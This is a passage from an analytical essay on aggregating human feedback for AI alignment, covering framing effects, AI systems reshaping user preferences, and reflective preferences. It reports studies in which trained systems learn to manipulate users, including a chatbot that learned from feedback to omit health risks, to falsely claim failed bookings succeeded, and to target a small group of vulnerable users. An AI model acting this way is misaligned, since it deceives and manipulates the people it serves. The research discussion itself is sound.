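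Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to ask whether perfect reasoning would remove the inconsistency. In a cafeteria, Joe chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has all of Joe's feelings, but also has complete information, unlimited intelligence and total self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts don't settle which is better overall. He still feels drawn to the more prominent item, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it. If a rational agent had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and there would be little reason to say that Joe had held it all along.

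Defenders of this view accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, because price ranks those options objectively. Similarly, a developer can treat a rater's preference for an answer with a wrong date as a mistake if the task is to judge accuracy. But there is no objective ranking of cake and fruit, or of two differently worded condolences.

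Hausman replied that one can identify a purified preference without assuming an inner agent. If someone cares about their health but sometimes binges on sugar and regrets it every time, their other attitudes are good evidence that they would prefer fruit to cake if they were rational. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops this reply by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns the process that produced a preference, from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be the one a person would hold if their attitudes were coherent, and no hidden mechanism has to produce it.

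This answers the psychological objection, but it helps a voting model only where a person's other attitudes favour one side. The person who binges on sugar also cares about their health and has often regretted the binges, whereas a rater who chose A but graded B higher may have no other attitudes that favour either answer.

The criticism applies directly to a random utility model that treats the stable values as a person's true preferences and everything else as distortion. It applies less directly to Bernheim and Rangel's relation, which doesn't assume such values. Infante and colleagues nevertheless consider their approach similar to purification, because it removes choices that impaired reasoning might have affected, and they call the version without any removals "rather unhelpful". Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls the general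 critique powerful but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives it. The relation does seem to escape the charge of inventing an inner agent, but it is a weak basis for voting because it often fails to rank the outputs that a developer must choose between.

### What advocates of social choice concede

Conitzer and colleagues themselves acknowledge that elicitation methods often assume people have well-defined, consistent preferences with some random noise, and that real people depart from this. They cite a study of kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their input had moral implications. They leave open whether developers should correct for such effects, and whether the "true" values behind them correspond to anything real. They also warn that a correction might remove valuable information, and that someone might abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

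The earlier calculation shows how easy the abuse would be. Suppose 47% of answers favour A. A developer who assumes that A's supporters err 25% of the time and B's supporters 5% will report that 60% of raters prefer A. A developer who swaps the two error rates will report 31% from the same answers and formula. If nobody can check the error rates against what raters really prefer, whoever sets the rates can decide which option wins.

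Conitzer and colleagues still think developers need social choice theory, because developers have to aggregate people's views even without an explicit vote. People affected by an AI system give conflicting feedback, and the system has to behave in some way. Fitting one reward model to that feedback already combines it, by a rule that Conitzer and colleagues consider opaque or flawed. If developers train on written principles instead, they have to decide who writes the principles and how to combine the writers' views. Building separate systems for groups that disagree might sometimes help, but a national government may want a single system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals may come into conflict.

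This is a good argument for choosing the rule openly, and it doesn't depend on true preferences. But it doesn't explain why raters' answers should decide the matter, since a coin toss would also settle a disagreement. Conitzer and colleagues offer three reasons for using wider input: it should make a system fairer, more accurate on questions of fact, and more acceptable to the public. These reasons depend on raters' answers to different degrees. Accuracy requires that raters' errors not all lean the same way. Fairness requires that the answers express something of the people who gave them. Public acceptance might require only that people agree to the procedure, but that includes how the developer asks the question as well as how it counts the votes.

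## The case that AI systems reshape the preferences they learn

Framing effects and preference reversals arise while someone is answering a question, but independence, the third part of the fixed-input assumption, can fail later, once a system trained on the answers starts talking to people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

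### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from its current state to a new one with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

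Carroll and colleagues add the person to this picture. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process is a tuple

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, and $\Theta$ the set of "cognitive states" the person can reach. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers whatever affects the person's judgment of the system, so it includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together, which is how the system's actions can change the person. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score the person would give a step when in cognitive state $\theta$.

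Each $R_\theta$ can score any step, including steps taken while the person was in some other state. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what a bartender should do when that person is drunk. The model therefore gives several scores for every action and has no rule for choosing among them.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed them and has his original preferences if it did nothing. His scores are as follows.

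| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best by both his original and his changed preferences. Never showing him the theories is best by the original ones, even if he has come to believe them, and always showing them is best by the changed ones.

To say that the system influenced Bob, one needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of inaction, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, and call the way a person's cognitive state would develop under it the natural evolution. A policy influences the person if it makes any other course of development more or less likely:

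$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon. A training objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This includes cases where the system has no plan to change anyone and the highest-scoring policy changes people only as a side effect.

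The definition depends on what counts as inaction, which can be unclear. Researchers have compared a social media feed with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all, and each comparison gives a different estimate of how much the feed changed people.

### Counting what people want at each moment

An obvious way to handle changing preferences is to judge each step by the person's preferences at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time objective. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks do roughly this, because a click reflects what the user wants at the time.

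Suppose Bob starts with his original preferences and the horizon is three steps. Doing nothing gives a reward of 10 at each step, for a total of 30. Showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 at the first step, but he likes them by the second, so the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The best policy therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist. With only two steps, the best policy would leave him alone, because showing him conspiracy theories would give a total of 0 and doing nothing would give 20.

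One could object that if Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have scored the first push far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that this would let the original Bob vote strategically, choosing his score to block the outcome. The changed Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues also point out that adding the scores assumes a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute.

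In their other counterexample, which is harder to attribute to bad numbers, the real-time objective selects influence that the person opposes both before and after their preferences change. The person originally scores inaction at 5 and a push at 0, then at 25 and 20 after the change. Both sets of preferences favour inaction at every step, but the changed scores are higher, so the best real-time policy over three steps is to push twice and then stop. This earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while never pushing earns 15. The same policy would earn 5 out of a possible 15 under the original preferences alone, and 65 out of a possible 75 under the changed preferences alone.

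### Why the first answer is not a safe one

If rewarding the system for later preferences causes trouble, perhaps developers should collect preferences once and ignore any changes. This approach, called the initial objective, resembles fitting a reward model at the start and then using it to train a system for long conversations. It works well for Bob, provided he starts with his original preferences.

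Suppose instead that he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers ask. The best policy then keeps showing him theories, and if he stopped believing them, it would push him back. This is preference lock-in, in which the system holds people to the preferences they had when it learned them. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. He would have come to question them on his own, but the chatbot keeps encouraging them. Retraining may not help, because someone who is locked in will ask for more of the same.

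Optimizing the initial objective can also lead people to abandon the preferences it counts. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will find he hates it. The best policy under his initial preferences is to get him writing and keep him writing permanently. But fulfilling his ambition makes him lose it, so the system continues to optimize for a preference he no longer has, while he would score each further step at −10.

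So ignoring changes in preferences doesn't remove the incentive to cause them. What someone wants now may be something that would change them.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. For each one, the table lists the preferences used to evaluate each step and what the best policy does to Bob and Derek. Bob starts with his original preferences and has a three-step horizon.

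| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Push Bob? | Push Derek? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at that step | Yes | No |
| Final | Those held at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial | Those held at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural-shifts | Those the person would have had under inaction | No | Yes |
| Constrained | Those held at that step, but the system may not alter their natural evolution | No | No |
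| Myopic | Those held at that step, with no regard for later steps | No | Yes |
| Privileged | One set chosen as authoritative | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable set, each with a veto | No | No |

The case for the final objective is that people often judge best in retrospect, but it ignores the person's earlier preferences. It favours pushing Bob even when there is only one step, because Bob would score the push at 100 after being pushed, but would score inaction at only 10 if left alone.

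Ordinary RLHF resembles this objective if each word of an answer counts as a step, because the rater judges the answer only after reading all of it, and by then it may have influenced them. If each complete answer counts as a step, RLHF looks myopic instead. Carroll and colleagues say both comparisons are loose, because a real reward model mixes the judgments of many people in many states of mind. They compare this mixing to the finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooling the judgments of different raters produces a Borda count.

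The natural-shifts objective allows for people changing their minds, but only in the ways they would have without the system. Carroll and other colleagues had tested a version on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender trained without any penalty for shifting preferences scored 7.49 by the preferences it had induced, but −0.08 by the users' initial preferences and −1.09 by those they would have developed with random recommendations. With a penalty, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Satisfaction fell by about 30% by the induced preferences but rose greatly by the other two, which looks like a good trade. However, the penalty can miss cases like Derek's. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition, so his natural preferences still favour pushing him into poetry.

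The constrained objective closes that gap by banning any policy that changes how preferences would naturally evolve. This prevents manipulation, but in most of the examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

Using a privileged objective avoids the question of timing because one set of preferences is treated as the right one. That set might be the person's preferences with known biases removed, or their coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. Someone still has to choose the set, and the choice can backfire. If the chosen preferences are Derek's ambitious ones, for example, the system pushes him away from them.

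The last objective, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It starts from a condition they call unambiguous desirability. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total score of policy $\pi$ when the preferences in $\theta$ judge every step. The policy must satisfy

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Every self the person could become must consider the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system follows one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy is at least as good by every set of preferences and better by at least one. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but both, like the present Taylor, think staying stuck is worst. A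 ParetoUD system may push Taylor either way, and it doesn't have to convert one self's points into another's.

The drawback of ParetoUD is its caution. Bob's original preferences rule out any push, so the system does nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real cases. Oddly, it also gives a veto to every self the system could bring about, including selves that only manipulation would produce. A system with more power to change people therefore has more potential selves to satisfy, and some of them may veto help that the actual person would welcome.

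### Long horizons and short ones

Optimizing the real-time objective changed Bob's preferences when the horizon was three steps, but not when it was two. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases with finitely many states and actions, no randomness, two possible sets of preferences, and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average real-time score per step can be higher after the change than any policy could make it without the change, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies change the person's preferences.

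The proof rests on the fact that the cost of changing someone is paid once and the benefit keeps coming. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem, because doing nothing brings him back, but the arithmetic is the same. The first push loses 110 points compared with inaction, and each later one gains 90, so influence pays when

$$90(H - 1) > 110$$

which first happens at $H = 3$. If Bob had scored the first push at −1,000, influence would start to pay at 13 steps. A stronger objection from the original Bob delays the incentive but doesn't remove it.

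This suggests training systems to look only one step ahead, but changing the horizon can replace one incentive to influence users with another. A myopic system would leave the original Bob alone, because its first push would lose 110 points and it would give no weight to the later gains. But it would always serve clickbait, which gets a click now and leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait loses more reward than it gains. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They also point out that a system with a longer horizon may learn how to make users addicted, which a myopic one couldn't.

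It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. It chooses one video at a time, without planning later ones. But the developers then collect data from the resulting sessions, refit the predictor, and deploy it again. Each refit measures how well the current policy does in the long run, and each new deployment improves on that policy. These are the two alternating steps of a standard reinforcement learning method. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy that a far-sighted system would have found.

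### Whether training finds these policies

The analysis so far assumes that we know exactly what the preferences are and how they change, and that training finds the best policy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a real language model would learn to influence people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

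The test closest to Bob's case involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good short-term experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful step. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

In another test, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them that it had worked. This also earned better ratings, but by hiding a fact rather than changing what the users wanted. The model of Carroll and colleagues covers both cases because its cognitive states include beliefs. The difference matters for the objection to voting models. A user who is lied to about a booking misreports a preference they still have, and better information could correct the report.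 But if the chatbot has talked someone into enjoying cigarettes, their rating may accurately report what they now prefer.

The most worrying result came from therapy-style conversations in which only some users would reward the chatbot for encouraging bad habits. Even when only 2% of users would do so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage their bad habits, while behaving well with everyone else. Training on examples from safety datasets did little to prevent this. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

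These users were simulated, so the experiment shows that training can find an incentive to influence users where one exists, but not how often real feedback contains one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that RLHF may reward AI models for manipulating users, and finds limited evidence on how much the models' capacity to manipulate will grow. How far deployed systems persuade and flatter people is a separate empirical question.

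Independence can also fail with no incentive at all. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who each estimate some quantity from their own observations and also consult one AI system. The system learns its answer from the users' beliefs. Each user treats its answer as independent evidence, although their own earlier belief helped to produce it, and so counts that belief twice. The system then learns from the result. With $N - 1$ users, let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the system gives each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives the system's, where 1 means as much as their own. If

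$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

the group is certain not to converge on the truth, and in simulations it settled on a confident false answer. At or below the threshold, it converges on the truth. A hundred users with both weights at 0.1 sit exactly on the line.

The theorem is about beliefs that have a right answer, and a taste in chatbot replies may not have one. To get closer to values, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people who held opinions on contested topics, such as a judge's legacy, and consulted an authority that summarised the group's own views. After 200 rounds on the judge's legacy, opinions that had started in two camps had clustered around one point. The simulated people were language models told how far to trust the authority, so this illustrates the mechanism more than it predicts what real users will do.

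### What this does to a vote

Suppose five users vote every round on how a chatbot should handle some political question. Three want approach X and two want approach Y. The chatbot follows the majority, so it uses X. The users don't vote on whether its answers should also contain a little advocacy for X. Suppose that when the answers do contain it, one supporter of Y switches to X before the next round. The table shows how many users are getting what they currently want.

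| Round | Without advocacy | With advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 17 |

The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. If developers train the chatbot to satisfy as many current voters as possible over the four rounds, it will do best by changing the voters' preferences, even though it follows the majority vote in every round and every user's current vote counts equally. Changing the voting rule wouldn't help, because by the third round the vote is unanimous. The choice of rule matters less when the system is better at producing agreement.

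A defender could say that the mistake is adding up satisfaction across rounds, and that a vote should only decide what happens next. Training for one round at a time does remove the reward for advocacy in this example, since both columns begin with 3. But it doesn't forbid advocacy, and it will favour it if the three supporters of X enjoy hearing their side praised.

Holding one vote at the start and keeping the result applies the initial objective to a group, and it risks lock-in. Asking people afterwards whether they approve applies the final objective, and it rewards the system for whatever makes them approve. A voting model must therefore specify when people vote and which of their votes count, which a rule for combining votes cast at one time cannot do.

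Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model extends naturally to a whole society, with $R_\theta$ standing for its aggregated preferences at a given time. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) likewise notes that AI systems could shift a society's preferences by changing those of enough individuals. Some social choice theorists have studied collective decisions over time, as in Kulkarni and Neth's *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020), but Carroll and colleagues say this work mostly ignores influence incentives. In one such model, the best rule may begin with actions that everyone dislikes if they bring later preferences into line.

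Giving each person a system trained on their own preferences would remove the need for a vote, but these systems would still influence what people prefer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours this approach, warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users towards commercially or politically useful preferences and then appears to serve their wishes.

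### Influence that people want

One reply is that changing people is often the goal. Students may come to like mathematics because a tutor taught it well, and people go to therapy to want different things. An AI system that left everyone's preferences unchanged would be a poor teacher, and Carroll and colleagues agree that changing preferences may be the main reason to build some systems. Kanwal and Tran go further and call influence "neither bad nor avoidable".

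Welcome influence is hard to tell from unwelcome influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. After exercising, she scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Bob's scores are the same. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but an objective that depends only on the scores and how they change must treat the two alike.

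*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that Carroll and colleagues' model leaves out what people want their preferences to be. Some users welcome the way a recommender changes their tastes and others don't, but penalising every unnatural shift treats them the same. For example, Diana might wish she enjoyed exercise, and Bob might not want to believe in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can express such wishes only indirectly. But a recommender can change these wishes too, so someone it has turned into a conspiracy theorist may be glad of the change, believing they have been shown the truth.

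Kanwal and Tran propose to let systems influence people within limits. They would limit conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term values. They would also require that the person, looking back with the preferences they end up with, not wish things had gone differently. By itself, that second limit would let the system convert Bob. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how well its other requirements work, including that values stay grounded in good evidence and that the system not manipulate people.

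Philosophers have had a similar argument about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Richard Pettigrew replied that a manipulated person might approve for the wrong reasons, and suggested requiring approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends this test from single nudges to whole policies. Helping a student who asks for help with calculus and is later glad of it passes the test. Bob's case fails, as it should, but so does Diana's, because on the couch she would rather be left alone.

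## Counting what people would want on reflection

Diana changes her mind about whether the trainer should nudge her between sitting on the couch and finishing her workout. Many people would trust her later view, because she isn't exhausted and has just remembered what exercise feels like. This suggests that developers could repair voting models by counting reflective preferences, meaning what people would prefer after better information and more thought, instead of what they say on the spot. The repair rejects the fourth premise of the argument against voting models, because it treats careful reflection as the privileged procedure.

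There are two ways to find out what someone prefers on reflection. In actual reflection, the person thinks again and gives a new answer. In hypothetical reflection, somebody else works out what the person would answer after thinking again, perhaps with the help of an AI system. Most of the philosophical theories are about hypothetical reflection, while most of the experiments with people test actual reflection.

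### Four ways to improve a preference

The version closest to a vote comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He ranks social arrangements by the average utility of everyone affected:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i$$

Here $U_i$ measures how well an arrangement satisfies person $i$'s preferences. Harsanyi derives the formula from a few axioms. Each person's preferences and the moral preferences of whoever is judging must satisfy the standard postulates of rational choice under risk. If at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B, the judge must prefer A. These axioms imply that the judge ranks arrangements by a weighted sum of individual utilities, and treating everyone equally makes the weights equal.

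Harsanyi holds that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is that person's own preferences. But he thinks it absurd that we should be as obliged to satisfy people's unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. He therefore adds up only people's true preferences, not the manifest preferences they show in their behaviour. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

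In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Medicine A would work and B wouldn't, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi concedes that informed preferences are "theoretical constructs" that nobody can observe directly.

This theory uses true preferences to exclude mistakes like Ron's from the sum and to supply the complete, consistent ranking that the axioms require. The definition is much better suited to the first purpose. SuperReasoner, who fits the definition, knew everything about the cake and the fruit and still lacked the overall ranking that the axioms require.

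The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted a test that relied on psychology alone. He proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which people repeatedly and vividly confront a desire with relevant information at times when it could make a difference. He counted a desire as rational if it survived this process. Someone who avoids swimming because of a childhood fright might lose the aversion after repeatedly picturing how safe the pool is. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this confuses conditioning with deliberation, and so separates healthy from unhealthy desires rather than rational from irrational ones. A desire might survive only because it is deeply ingrained, which is a particular worry for desires that people formed by adjusting to poor options.

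Both theories ask what a better-informed version of the person would want, but that version may want things that wouldn't be good for the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. It doesn't follow that a difficult theorem would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton's solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. On his account, the labourer's good is what the informed self would want the labourer to want, given the labourer's actual situation.

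The fourth version is for a very powerful AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should act on what humanity would want in this sense "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together.

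Yudkowsky gives three measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would not understand his own extrapolated wishes.

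Coherent extrapolated volition also combines people's wishes, but not by majority. A muddled, minor preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose that out of 100 people, 60 want something with a strength of 0.1 each and 10 oppose it with a strength of 1 each. Adding up the strengths gives 6 in favour and 10 against. Like Harsanyi's average, this method needs a way to compare how strongly different people want things.

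### Can one adviser compare whole lives?

A fully informed adviser would have to know what every available life is like. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single vantage point allows this, and Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument. An adviser who lived the lives one after another would remember the earlier ones, and so couldn't experience the later ones as the actual person would. For example, someone who remembers a career in a distant city can't experience the contentment of a villager who has never wondered about leaving. If the adviser instead forgot each life before starting the next, they might reach conflicting judgments in different lives and would need some further way to settle them.

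Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means cultivating certain sensibilities or suppressing them. To appreciate either life fully, you normally have to already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would adapt so completely to each that no independent personality would be left to prefer one of them.

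Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments count only against theories that require knowing everything. A theory could instead be based on what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. Gwern lists further replies from two theses. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate enough without being precise, since people manage with rough rankings every day. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can judge a life from facts about it, without having lived it.

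These replies seem good enough for most AI feedback. A rater comparing two answers about televisions needs a few facts and some time, but doesn't need to live other lives. The objection is more serious for coherent extrapolated volition, which is meant to guide choices about what humanity becomes.

Rosati also argued that people might not care what their informed selves want for them. Someone without empathy may be unmoved by the advice of an informed self who has it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that people's ideals about who they want to be already motivate them in part, so an informed self who takes those ideals into account can still have authority. This answer works for people who would like to be more empathetic. If someone has no such wish, counting the informed self's preference as that person's vote looks more like replacing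 the voter.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives up the single vantage point and proposes that what matters about a life is how you feel about it while you are leading it. This view gives a sensible answer for Derek, who would hate being a poet, but it doesn't protect Bob, who is very satisfied once he has become a conspiracy theorist.

### When the order of two arguments decides the answer

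The order in which people reflect on things can affect what they conclude. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who comes from an isolated island and has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education before he could say how to program an AI, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs.

A much shorter process can have the same problem. Suppose a rater is undecided between a candid answer and a kind one. We can represent the rater's leaning as a number that starts at zero, with positive values favouring candour and negative values favouring kindness. Each side has one argument with a strength of 2. The rater halves the strength of any argument that goes against their current leaning.

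If the rater reads the argument for candour first, they move to 2, then back to 1 after reading the argument for kindness, and end up favouring candour. In the other order, they move to −2, then to −1, and end up favouring kindness. Reading both arguments again in the same order takes the first result to 2 and the second to −2, so more reflection increases the difference. If two of five raters firmly favour candour, two firmly favour kindness and the fifth is undecided, the person who chooses the order in which the fifth rater reads the arguments decides the vote.

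A defender could say that discounting opposing arguments is the sort of careless reasoning that true preferences exclude. If both arguments count in full, their order makes no difference. But then the rater ends at zero and still has no preference to count.

Path dependence doesn't require bad reasoning either. In an example from Shemmer, a person's informed self converts to a religion, which the information permits but doesn't require. Another informed version of the same person could reasonably not have converted. Both know the same facts and neither has made a mistake, so we can't choose between them by requiring that people be fully informed.

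Developers could vary the order and count only the conclusions that people reach either way, much as Bernheim and Rangel count only choices that hold under every frame. The undecided rater would then drop out of the vote. Yudkowsky similarly proposes that if people's extrapolated wishes spread out, the AI should leave the options open and wait for humanity to decide, and that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Fred doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he presumably wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips in any of his possible futures. This approach is a good way to rule out disasters, but it doesn't answer the contested questions that made a vote seem necessary.

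### Who decides what counts as better thinking

Someone has to define improved reflection, and the four versions already differ. Harsanyi discounts emotions that get in the way of rational choice, while Brandt and Railton want information to be vivid. A rater judging whether a chatbot should tell a frightened patient the exact odds of survival might say yes when calm, but prefer a gentler answer after vividly imagining the fear. Either state could count as the better-informed one, so the developer's choice between them determines which answer is preferred.

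Railton's theory also has to restrict what the adviser can recommend. As Shemmer points out, an informed self might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. He might want this only out of a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer, which wouldn't show that hard work is good for him. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the theory is supposed to define. Shemmer proposes instead that the adviser must be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to somebody the actual self has good reason to trust.

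Yudkowsky notes that calling a procedure an extrapolation of Fred's wishes doesn't make it one. Someone could give that name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Coherent extrapolated volition addresses this partly by extrapolating people in the way they would want to be extrapolated. But a programmer still has to write the initial procedure that works out how they would want it done.

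Yudkowsky also says that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following his deeper wishes over his protests. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI, but a company that adjusts its raters' answers to what they "would" have said is in much the same position as the politician. Conitzer and colleagues had a similar worry about corrections for bias.

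The natural safeguard is to let people do their own reflecting. Harsanyi reaches this conclusion when he discusses drug addiction. An addict has strong reasons both to quit and to continue, and Harsanyi says only the addict's own considered judgment can settle which is in the addict's interest. An addict who decides after careful thought to quit has an informed preference for quitting, even if they lack the willpower to do it, and one who carefully decides to continue has an informed preference for continuing. This takes power away from the theorist, but it also means the theorist can't claim to know what people would want before they have worked it out.

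In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists ideal preferences as one possible target for alignment, alongside instructions, intentions, actual choices, interests and values. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. People would reflect on the principles governing the system, so developers wouldn't need an idealised verdict on every answer. Developers would still have to decide who takes part and what information they receive.

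### Does reflection find a preference or make one?

Careful reflection can take priority over other ways of eliciting preferences if it uncovers a preference the person already had, but it looks more like another elicitation method if it constructs a new one.

A comment under Gwern's post quotes a 2005 argument about this by the philosopher David Enoch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged battery makes the reading more likely to be right. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no such reason to check. Similarly, if a person's preferences determine what is good for them, it is unclear why the preferences they would have if calm and informed should have more authority than the ones they have now.

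One answer is that people already have aims which better information serves. Ron wants to recover, and medicine A is how to do it, while Fred wants the diamond. Improving their information makes sense by their own standards, and we can fairly say that they discover what they wanted by reflecting. The choice between the candid and kind answers is different because the undecided rater had no earlier aim that favoured either one. Any preference that rater forms on reflection is constructed, though under better conditions than most.

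Harsanyi comes close to admitting that there may be no underlying preference to find. What he calls spurious preferences include fashionable tastes that people pretend to have until they no longer know what they really like. He would exclude these tastes from the count, but it is hard to see what would replace them.

So the repair only partly answers the fourth premise. It gives a reason to overrule answers that rest on factual mistakes or conflict with the person's own aims. In other cases, a developer still has a good reason to prefer reflective answers, because people gave them with more knowledge and care. But that doesn't show that these answers match what people preferred beforehand.

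### Rating advice after seeing what happened

The clearest evidence that later judgments can be better comes from a study of shopping advice. People who rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation must guess how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the rating comes after the outcome.

In their marketplace, a customer chooses among three products and may need a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the full product details. The customer's actual benefit is

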